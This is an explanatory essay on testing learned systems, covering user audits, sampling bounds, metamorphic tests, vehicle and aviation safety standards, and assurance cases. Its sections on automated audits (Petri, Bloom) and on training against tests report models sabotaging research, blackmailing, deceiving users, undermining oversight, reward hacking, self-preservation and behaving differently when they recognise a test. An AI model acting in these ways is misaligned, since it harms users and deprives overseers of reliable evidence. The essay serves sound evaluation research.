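One person's checks cover very little, but many people's can reveal a pattern. A well-known example began when a student posted pictures on Twitter and noticed that the automatic cropping kept choosing the white faces for the preview. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that Twitter had already run an internal check for bias. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some investigations by users have led large companies to change their algorithms or stop using them.

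In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool to help people do this deliberately. They asked 45 students to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from descriptions, and the students submitted 164 reports. In 74 percent of the reports, the student had compared the results of different descriptions. One participant saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", which were much better in quality. The comparison revealed a problem even though nobody could say what the correct picture was.

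Ten people who evaluate such systems for companies reviewed the tool and the reports, and found the reports useful. But the students tended to focus on the same characteristics of the people affected. Of the tags they used to say whom a problem affected, 37 percent concerned race and 32 percent gender, and some combinations, such as income and age, appeared in no report. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the students would have found without the tool.

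*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes two further limits on such audits. No fixed group of people can cover everything that users might ask a generative model, and inventing test cases takes more effort than reviewing existing ones. The paper also describes IndieLabel, a tool that reduces the work for models that classify sentiment in text rather than generate text. A user labels a few examples, and the tool predicts how that person would judge the rest. This is the same idea as WYSIWYT/ML's copied ticks, and again some of the predicted judgements will be wrong.

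Researchers often test a chatbot by writing prompts that imitate a user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how someone interacts with a personalised tool. If a chatbot adapts to what Ana has told it over several months, a stranger's prompts won't produce the answers she gets. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects people's real conversations, along with what they wanted and whether they thought they got it.

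### What users need from the code

Ana also has reasons to care about the code. The filter could put every message in the right folder while the email program sends copies of her mail to an advertiser or has a security hole that lets strangers read it. She would find neither problem by checking her folders.

These are good reasons to want someone to inspect the code, but they don't make a test of the training code any more informative about her filing. Correct implementation isn't enough for privacy either, because if the company designed the program to upload everyone's mail, correct code will upload it. Ana needs to know what the program is supposed to do with her messages, and to have evidence from someone competent that it does nothing else.

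Users can investigate part of this themselves. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that lets ordinary web users examine how their personal attributes affect the content sites recommend to them. It works because the effect appears in the output, which usually isn't true of what a company stores on its servers.

Consistency is easier to observe, because a user can ask the same question twice. Users can be the first to notice the effects of a fault in the code, as Claude's users were in August 2025, but they generally need an engineer to find the fault.

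### When the user can't judge the answer

Ana knows where a message belongs, but she may not know whether a rash needs a doctor. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) lists misdiagnosis and inaccurate legal advice among the harms that wrong answers can cause. It adds that people can't easily verify an answer that cites no sources, and that a model may misrepresent the sources it does cite. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews research in which people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. In another study, some chatbot users trusted answers because they "sounded reasonable".

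Judging medical advice requires a doctor or, better still, a record of what happened to the patients. Patients are still asking about the model's behaviour, since they want to know whether the advice is right for someone with their symptoms. A realistic test would have patients ask the questions and doctors judge the advice. If doctors wrote the questions, they would describe the symptoms clearly, whereas a worried patient might leave out the important one.

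Even in an unfamiliar field, a lay user can test a model by asking the same question again in different words. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but people tend to forget that answers that agree may both be wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites a finding that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct.

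### What developers should tell users

A general warning is probably not enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed. Such a warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check.

Ana's company could do much better with what it already has. It could tell her when she filed the 50 held-out messages and that the filter got 44 of them right, then show her the other six. If four of the six come from her sister, she will learn more from reading them than from the 88 percent accuracy figure. The program could then suggest a few new messages for her to check each month, some that the filter classified with low confidence and some unlike anything in its training data.

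Chatbot developers could report results separately for each kind of question people ask, and say who judged the answers. They should also give people something to check, because a phrase like "studies show" makes an answer sound better supported without helping anyone verify it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9 percent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported.

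Explanations need care for the same reason. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* summarises research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI and expressions of uncertainty reduced it. People should rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so developers should test explanations on both and drop any that mainly make wrong answers more convincing.

Finally, users need to know when the model changes. If the company retrains Ana's filter on Monday, it should tell her that day, because what she learned from testing the old filter may no longer be true.

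## What tests of learned behaviour can establish

Suppose the company tests Ana's retrained filter on 300 of her messages, chosen at random, and she agrees with the folder it assigned to each one. The filter may still make mistakes, but they are probably rare, and a short calculation shows how common they could be.

### Random samples from real use

If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1 percent, a filter would get through 300 tests cleanly only 4.9 percent of the time. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set the chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

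$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. A limit of 1 percent requires about 300 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. At 20 messages a day, Ana would need about 411 years to receive that many.

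The 95 percent describes the method. If the failure rate is really above the limit, a clean run happens less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular filter is below the limit also depends on what Ana had reason to believe beforehand. (If she thought every failure rate equally likely, it comes to about 95 percent as well.)

One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the true error rate to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent. The original filter got 44 of 50 held-out messages right, a measured error rate of 12 percent, but the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of 22 percent.

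The rule depends on five assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample of the inputs the model meets in use. A sample from a quiet August may not represent Ana's mail in December.
- The tests are independent. If the company picks 30 email threads and tests ten messages from each, and the filter treats all the messages in a thread alike, it has really run 30 tests. The limit is then about 10 percent.
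- Someone notices every failure. If Ana overlooks half of the filter's mistakes, the limit doubles to 2 percent.
- The company doesn't keep trying new versions until one passes. If it tests 20 versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through its own 300 tests cleanly.
- The model stays the same afterwards.

Even when all of these hold, the limit applies only to Ana's mail as a whole. If 15 of the 300 messages came from her sister, the filter could still misfile up to 18 percent of her sister's mail. The rule also counts a lost newsletter and a lost hospital appointment as one failure each.

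### Tests of particular abilities

A random sample contains few unusual inputs, so developers also write tests for specific abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues made this systematic for language software with CheckList, a method they published in 2020. A tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple examples with known answers. The second changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. The third changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated it" to a film review shouldn't make a model rate the review as more positive.

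A failure on such a test identifies an ability that needs work. The share of tests that fail is harder to interpret, because it depends on the examples the tester wrote. Suppose a model fails 40 percent of the negation tests, and 2 percent of customers' sentences contain a negation. Negation then causes errors in about 0.8 percent of customers' sentences, if their negations resemble the tester's. The 2 percent figure has to come from records of real use.

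*HumanSightBench* (2026) is a recent suite of this kind for models that answer questions about pictures. It has 2,876 questions in seven categories of visual perception, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models got 65.6 percent right when given three tries at each question. The results by category show where each model is weak but not why. A model can also give the right answer without using the relevant part of the picture.

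### Changing one thing

Metamorphic relations can test a finished model as well as training code. A bank might require that its loan model give the same verdict when someone changes only the applicant's name:

$$m(x) = m(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the application $x$ with a different name. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong by the bank's requirement, although the tester may not know which.

This gives a minimum error rate without anyone having to judge the applications. Suppose the bank tries 1,000 applications with two names each, and the verdict changes for 40 of them. At least 40 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, so the error rate on these inputs is at least 2 percent. The relation gives no maximum, since a model that refuses everyone never changes its verdict.

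In an invariance test, the tester has to know that the change is irrelevant. An applicant's name shouldn't affect a loan decision, but a message should often go in a different folder if it comes from Ana's manager instead of her sister. A test that swapped these senders and expected the same folder would report correct filing as a failure.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI has the opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model sabotaged the research much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The name should have made no difference, because it gives an AI no better reason for sabotage. The researchers suspect that training had linked good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so the model behaved worse when playing another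 character.

Stress tests change the inputs more broadly, for example by using blurred pictures or customers from another country. If a tester measures the error rate separately for each kind of input, the results can also predict what will happen when the mix changes. Suppose Ana's filter misfiles 2 percent of ordinary messages but 60 percent of relatives' messages about money. If the second kind rises from 2 to 10 percent of her mail, the overall error rate rises from

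$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 3.2\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 7.8\%$$

This prediction assumes that the error rate within each kind stays the same. It can't cover a kind of message that nobody tested.

Results from one setting don't always carry over to another, even when the change looks minor. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports that one customer-service agent's runs broke down 9.8 percent of the time when it read all its documents in English, but only 0.65 percent of the time when the descriptions of its tools were in Chinese. Changing the language of the simulated customers had opposite effects in two sets of tasks, so testing only one set could easily have led to the wrong general conclusion about language.

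### Asking more than once

Two models can both be 97 percent accurate and fail in different ways. The first has a 3 percent chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. The second gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, and is wrong on 3 percent of questions. One try per question can't distinguish them. With four tries, the first model gets all four right on $0.97^4$, or 88.5 percent, of questions, while the second still gets all four right on 97 percent. A user can catch most of the first model's mistakes by asking twice, but can't catch any of the second model's that way.

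*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this kind of reliability in 18 models. Its 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants, are easy for people. One example is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try and succeeded at least once on every family. But they averaged 85.8 percent when a family counted only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants.

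The lower figure comes from a stricter requirement, so it doesn't contradict the higher one. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and can check the answer needs the single-try figure, while a company running the same task unattended every night needs something closer to the figure for consistent success.

Neither figure measures how often models make elementary mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for models. They based a family on a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a person who never uploads a picture would probably see fewer mistakes.

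A test's settings can matter as much as repeating it. Huo and colleagues studied two models and ran each of their 506 video tests under four settings, which changed how much of the video a model used at a time. In 30 percent of the results with a clear majority verdict, at least one setting gave a different verdict from the others. Testing under only one setting would have recorded each of these as a plain pass or fail.

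### Automated audits

Nobody has a collection of all the situations in which an AI agent might deceive its user, and building even one realistic situation by hand takes a lot of work. Developers therefore use other language models to build the situations and read the results. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a widely used tool for this, which works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language. In one example, an AI adviser at a wealth-management firm finds a file saying that it will be updated tomorrow to favour risky investments, because they earn the firm higher fees.
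2. An auditor model turns the description into a simulation. It writes the instructions for the target (the model under test), plays the user, and makes up the results when the target opens a file or runs a command.
3. The auditor adjusts its approach to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it for things like deceiving the user or trying to avoid shutdown.
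5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and often rewrites the scenario.

Anthropic used its test tool Petri to run 111 scenarios on 14 models and found examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with people who wanted to do harm. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which used 181 scenarios, newer models generally did better than their predecessors. A third version of Petri can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that a nonprofit had taken over Petri's development. Anthropic said this would help people see the results as neutral.

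A single transcript can establish that a behaviour is possible. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud in simulated workplaces. No number of transcripts without such behaviour would disprove that it is possible. But a transcript can't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because researchers write the scenarios to provoke it. Anthropic warns that scores from the auditing tool Petri are rarely useful in absolute terms. They are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios.

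Anthropic's second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a specific behaviour occurs. Models analyse a description of the behaviour, invent many scenarios that might bring it out, and act out each scenario with the target model. A judge then scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions.

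The researchers also checked the scores against human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ones. They then instructed models to show ten peculiar habits, one at a time, and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. Bloom could do so for every habit except self-promotion. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

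The $3/n$ rule applies to Bloom, but it bounds how often a behaviour occurs only among scenarios that the same setup would generate. If 300 independently generated scenarios produce no deception, deception occurs in fewer than about 1 percent of such scenarios. Real users may make requests that the scenario-generating model would never produce.

A low score can also mean that the auditor wasn't very good. One of the ten habits was growing more and more enthusiastic. When Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios as the auditor, the model with this habit scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 as the auditor the difference was only 1 point. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the habit.

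Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much an audit depends on what the auditor is given to read. They used Petri on coding agents, usually running 20 audits for each of four pairings of auditor and target. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target doing a related benchmark, the scores for reward hacking rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the rise also occurred when the auditor got only a summary of the benchmark, apparently because the summary helped it think of better ways to tempt the target.

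Giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate had the opposite effect in two pairings, where the scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The targets were the same models throughout. Two audits can therefore be compared only if the auditor and its materials were the same, and even then the ranking might change with a different auditor. (The two other behaviours they studied, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, showed no consistent effect.)

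Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the test is easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri's transcripts passed for real ones. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the transcripts' score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. They found no significant change in reward hacking, but when Slater and colleagues used the same materials, the scores fell in three out of four pairings. More realistic audits are probably better, but nobody yet knows how much realism changes the results.

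### When training has used the test

A test loses much of its value once developers have trained a model on similar cases. For example, in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more of this data reduced it to about 1 percent.

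These gains didn't carry over to separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call this kind of training risky, since it can remove the evidence of a problem without fixing most of the problem.

Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own gave a different result. This data looked much less like the test, but about one twenty-eighth as much of it gave the same improvement. The model also did better in a separate assessment. The two training methods had therefore produced models that behaved differently outside the test but whose test scores were too similar to tell them apart.

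Developers who publish a score should therefore say whether training included anything like the test. To check whether good behaviour extends beyond the training scenarios, they need to test a different kind of situation, because a model that has learned to refuse blackmail in one fictional office will probably refuse it in the next. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way.

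### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A spelling test has little construct validity as a test of intelligence, however carefully someone marks it. Tests of language models often have this problem, because they are named after broad qualities like "sycophancy" and "reasoning" but their scores come from something much more specific.

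Slater and colleagues used an existing sycophancy test in which a user asks "Are you sure?" after the model has answered. Its automatic scorer looked for apologetic language, so it would have counted a model as sycophantic for apologising even if the model kept its answer, and it could have missed a model that changed its answer without apologising. They added a second scorer, a language model that checked whether the answer had changed.

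Low scores can mislead in the same way. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic by putting opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunities, so the scores had fallen partly because the test now also measured attention.

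High scores also need careful interpretation. Some models in the original Petri study reported their fictional employers for wrongdoing, but this may not show concern for the public, because they sometimes did so when the company was doing something harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic concluded that how the story was told influenced the models considerably, separately from any ethical reasoning.

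One remedy is to have experts check whether a test measures the quality it is named for. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a review by 19 experts in fields such as psychology and communication. They judged whether sample conversations properly tested 18 measures of how AI affects people, and gave their own pass or fail verdicts. Several experts rated the same conversations on four of the measures, and they agreed least about "scaffolded learning". The automatic ratings also tended to match human ratings less well where people disagreed with each other. A precise score for a quality is hard to trust if experts can't agree on whether a conversation shows it.

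Another remedy is to try the test on models known to have the quality, as Gupta and colleagues did with their ten habits. This can show that the test responds to that quality, but showing that it responds to nothing else requires models that differ in other ways, such as one that is very polite but never changes a correct answer.

### Faults in the tests themselves

A test of behaviour usually includes code, instructions and an answer key, and any of these can be wrong. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for contradictions among these parts. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks, they found 12 faults that its creators confirmed. The instructions for one task specified a data file, but the reference solution used a different one. Another task required a list of drugs written as chemical formulas in a standard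 notation, but the scoring code searched the list for ordinary drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks several times. On 50 tasks from another benchmark, five models together found 83.3 percent of the problems that experts had identified independently, and the check cost less than $15. The check is cheap enough to run on any benchmark before publication, although a person still has to decide which reported problems are real.

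Results can also point to faulty questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that isn't there, and in another a typing error has corrupted the answer marked as correct. On each of the three questions the paper reproduces, the models all chose the same "wrong" answer. Such agreement hints at a bad answer key, as it did with the ImageNet pictures. No doctor has reviewed the 107 questions, so some may be good questions that the models can't answer.

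The most serious recent example comes from Chen's study of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests by changing records in a database. To decide whether an agent succeeded, the scoring code resets the database, carries out the correct actions and compares the result with a record of the state the agent left. This scores the agent correctly, but the code then leaves the database in its corrected state.

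The benchmark's own program scores each run once, so the leftover state does no harm. Chen's program scored the runs again after they had ended. By then the database contained the correct solution, so the program was comparing that solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without doing anything would have passed the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent.

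| Agent | Success with the faulty scoring | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault changed the order as well as the scores. DeepSeek's model appeared to be level with the best and was actually well behind two of the others. (The difference between those two is small enough to be chance.)

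Two quick checks can catch many faults of this kind. An agent that does nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass. Chen built eight checks, including these two, and tested them by planting faults in the scoring code. The checks detected 54 of the 57 faults that had a measurable effect. The other three were the same fault in three settings. It suppressed an error that one of the checks relied on, so that check reported that it didn't apply.

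Even a deliberate change to the scoring can make an average misleading. Huo and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a video model. Switching methods raised its accuracy from 48.5 to 51.1 percent, but the number of tests it got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more tests ended in ties, which didn't count. The result changed on 214 of the 506 tests, 114 of them for the worse. A team that checks only whether accuracy has gone up would have approved the change without looking at any of the changed results.

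Judge models can also leave gaps in the results, because they sometimes refuse to rate a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate the auditor's conduct in 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about weapons of mass destruction or hacking. A second judge supplied most of the missing ratings. Without them, the average would have excluded many of the transcripts on the most dangerous subjects.

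### Evidence from inside the model

All of these tests measure what a model does, but inspecting how it works can sometimes settle questions that no test on the available data could. The spam filter from the students' mail is a list of words, so a person who knows that Ana gets real invoices could read it, find "invoice" and see the problem in seconds. Ana's two-word filter is just as easy to check, and inspecting its six numbers covers every input because they determine what it does with all four possible kinds of message.

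Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so researchers look for patterns in its internal values that correspond to something recognisable, such as honesty. In the model trained on risky financial data, shifting the internal values in the "honesty" direction roughly halved the misaligned answers, which is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. But about a fifth of the answers were still misaligned, so measuring that direction alone would be an incomplete guide to whether an answer is safe.

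Evidence from a model's internals also needs construct validity, meaning that it must measure what researchers take it to measure. Researchers name a direction in the model's activations "honesty" because of the examples they used to find it, but it may partly track something else, such as a formal tone. They have to test it on cases where they already know whether the model was honest, usually because they observed or planted the behaviour.

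An internal measure could be most useful where a model's words and actions don't show why it behaved as it did. Anthropic counted how often models recognised Petri's scenarios as tests, but included only cases where a model said so in its written reasoning. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and an internal measure could in principle detect this.

When a behaviour is rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones. In a million answers, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged answers are deceptive. A flag alone therefore doesn't establish that a particular answer is deceptive. The detector is still useful, because people can find 90 of the deceptive answers by reading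 about 10,000 answers, and without it they would have to read about 900,000.

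## Combining evidence about code and about behaviour

A company that wants to sell a car or aircraft containing a learned model has to show that the whole product is safe, so it needs evidence about both the code and the model's behaviour. The standards in these industries treat code and behaviour as separate problems that the company should address.

### Cars that work as designed

Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to brake automatically for pedestrians, and it hits somebody. A memory fault may have erased the camera image, or every part may have worked properly and the network still failed to recognise a man carrying a ladder.

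ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers the memory fault because it deals with hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including software. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), it explicitly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers cases like the ladder. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification or the system's performance isn't good enough. The introduction to ISO 21448 explains that ISO 26262 addresses faults that make a system deviate from its intended function, which is assumed to be safe. A system without such faults can still be dangerous if it can't perceive its surroundings correctly, and this applies particularly to machine learning.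 ISO 21448 has separate steps for known and unknown scenarios. A manufacturer that has thought of people with ladders must test for them, and it must also estimate the risk from scenarios it hasn't thought of.

ISO concedes that someone could call an insufficiency a systematic fault, meaning a design fault present in every copy of a product, but it keeps the two apart because they need different remedies. That is sensible, since reviewing the car's software will not improve how the network handles ladders. But a bug in the training code is hard to classify this way. It is an ordinary software fault, but the training code is not shipped with the car, where the bug appears only as poor performance.

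ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. One clause covers how far a manufacturer can trust the frameworks and tools it used to develop the model, and the training bug would naturally fall under it. Under ISO 26262, the scrutiny a software tool needs already depends on whether a malfunction in it could put an error into the car, and on how likely later steps are to catch that error.

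Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to construct its own argument that its system is safe. The document doesn't set a maximum error rate for manufacturers. ISO says that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements of that kind.

All three documents are under revision. The new draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262, which includes the rules on tools, went out for a 12-week vote on October 14, 2026, so the 2018 edition is still the published one. The second edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) marks it for revision. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) lists a project, registered on October 7, for the first part of a full ISO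 8800 series. Work on a companion report about measuring the safety of vehicle AI began in June, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

(For AI in general, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a series on testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119. Its second part, from 2025, explains how to apply the existing software-testing standards to AI systems.)

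### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers traditionally develop aircraft software from written requirements and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts that this doesn't work for the trained parts of a system. Its guidance proposes "learning assurance", planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result performs well enough on new data.

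Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. In an earlier project, which EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes, EASA and the company Daedalean turned this into a W, because engineers test the model once after training and again after installing it on its final hardware. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the steps might go like this:

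1. The engineers write down what the network must do and the conditions in which it must do it, such as daylight and at least 5 kilometres of visibility. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain. They are the assumption $\varphi$ in the terms of Russell and colleagues.
2. They collect and label images, and check that the labels are right and that the images cover all the stated conditions.
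3. They choose the type of network, the objective and the settings, and record their reasons.
4. They train the network.
5. They test the trained network on images it has never met, including images with glare or a dirty lens.
6. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, often by storing its numbers with fewer digits.
7. They test the converted network on that computer.
8. Someone independent reviews the data and the learning process, and the engineers check the result against the original requirements.

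Ordinary software around the network, such as the code that crops the image, has to meet the existing rules for aircraft software.

Testing twice may seem excessive, but Ana's filter shows why it is necessary. After her four corrections, the trained filter puts the anniversary message in Family with a score of 53 percent. Suppose her phone saves memory by rounding each stored fraction to the nearest sixteenth. Work's share of the mail becomes 9/16, and its fractions for "invoice" and "dinner" become 4/16 and 1/16. Family's three numbers become 7/16, 1/16 and 5/16. The scores are now

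$$\text{Work: } \frac{9 \times 4 \times 1}{16^3} = \frac{36}{4096} \qquad \text{Family: } \frac{7 \times 1 \times 5}{16^3} = \frac{35}{4096}$$

The phone puts the message back in Work. The training code is correct, the trained model's output matches Ana's choice, and the phone rounds as its designers intended, so only a test on the phone would find the problem.

EASA grades aircraft components by how severe a failure could be. At first, it will reject any component trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, in the top two grades, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It says that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet. The *Machine Learning Application Approval* project, which EASA managed, spent two years looking for such methods.

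EASA's guidance isn't yet law either. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until August 12. In a separate proposal, EASA set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the regulator was moving towards requirements for particular domains. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists ED-324, the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft, as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

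### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim, such as "this car brakes for pedestrians early enough in the conditions where it will drive". Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test result, a proof or a review. They also state the assumptions behind each step. A reader who doubts the main claim can then find the step that looks weak.

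The best-known method for building a safety argument for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages adds a part to the argument.

| Stage | What the developers have to argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements for the learned component follow from the dangers of the whole system. |
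| Requirements | Precise targets for performance and robustness capture those safety requirements. |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those targets. |
| Learning | The developers chose and trained the model in a suitable way, and it meets the targets on their own test data. |
| Verification | The model also meets the targets on data that its developers haven't had access to. |
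| Deployment | The model still meets them as part of the real system. |

If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one. For example, if a network fails to detect people carrying ladders, it might need more training images of them, or the original requirement might not have covered pedestrians who carry things in enough detail. No stage is dedicated to the training code, so a team that worries about bugs has to add its own claim that the code is correct.

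The people who write assurance cases usually want them to succeed, which is a serious weakness. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its makers had recently completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. A diagram of claims and evidence can make such an assumption look like a conclusion. One defence is to write down, before testing, what result would show each claim to be false.

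### A plan for Ana's filter

Ana's company could claim that she can safely let the filter sort her mail. The table divides that into eight smaller claims.

| About | Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The training code calculates the fractions that naive Bayes prescribes. | Compare it with a second program on her training messages, and try the necessary metamorphic relations. | A fraction differs by more than rounding allows, or a relation fails. |
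| Code | Her phone files messages as the trained model does. | Run both on 1,000 messages. | Any message changes folder. |
| Code | Mail from her manager never goes to Family. | Send messages from the manager's address with neither word, either word and both. | One of them goes to Family. |
| Data | The labels match her judgement. | Ana refiles 50 training messages without seeing where they were. | She disagrees with more than two labels. |
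| Data | The training messages resemble her current mail. | Compare the types of sender with last month's. | A type that makes up 5 percent of last month's mail is missing. |
| Model | It misfiles at most 5 percent of her mail. | Ana judges 59 new messages, chosen at random. | She finds seven or more mistakes. |
| Model | It misfiles at most 20 percent of her sister's mail. | Ana judges 14 new messages from her sister, chosen at random. | She finds six or more mistakes. |
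| Use | She sees urgent messages in time. | For a month, Ana notes every message she opened too late. | A message that needed an answer that day waited until the next. |

The claim about her manager is under "code" because the model can't fulfil it. The two-word filter doesn't take the sender as an input, so a note from the manager that mentions dinner goes to Family. The company has to add a hand-written rule that checks the sender before the model runs. This is often a good way to handle a requirement that someone can state exactly, because testers can then check it as they would any other software.

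If Ana finds no mistakes in 59 messages, the company can be 95 percent confident that the filter's error rate is below 5 percent. Seven or more mistakes would be evidence against this, because a filter with a 5 percent error rate would make that many only about 3 percent of the time. One to six mistakes would leave the claim undecided. The company could then test a fresh sample of 124 messages and allow up to two mistakes, but with this second attempt, the chance of passing a filter that is wrong exactly 5 percent of the time rises from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

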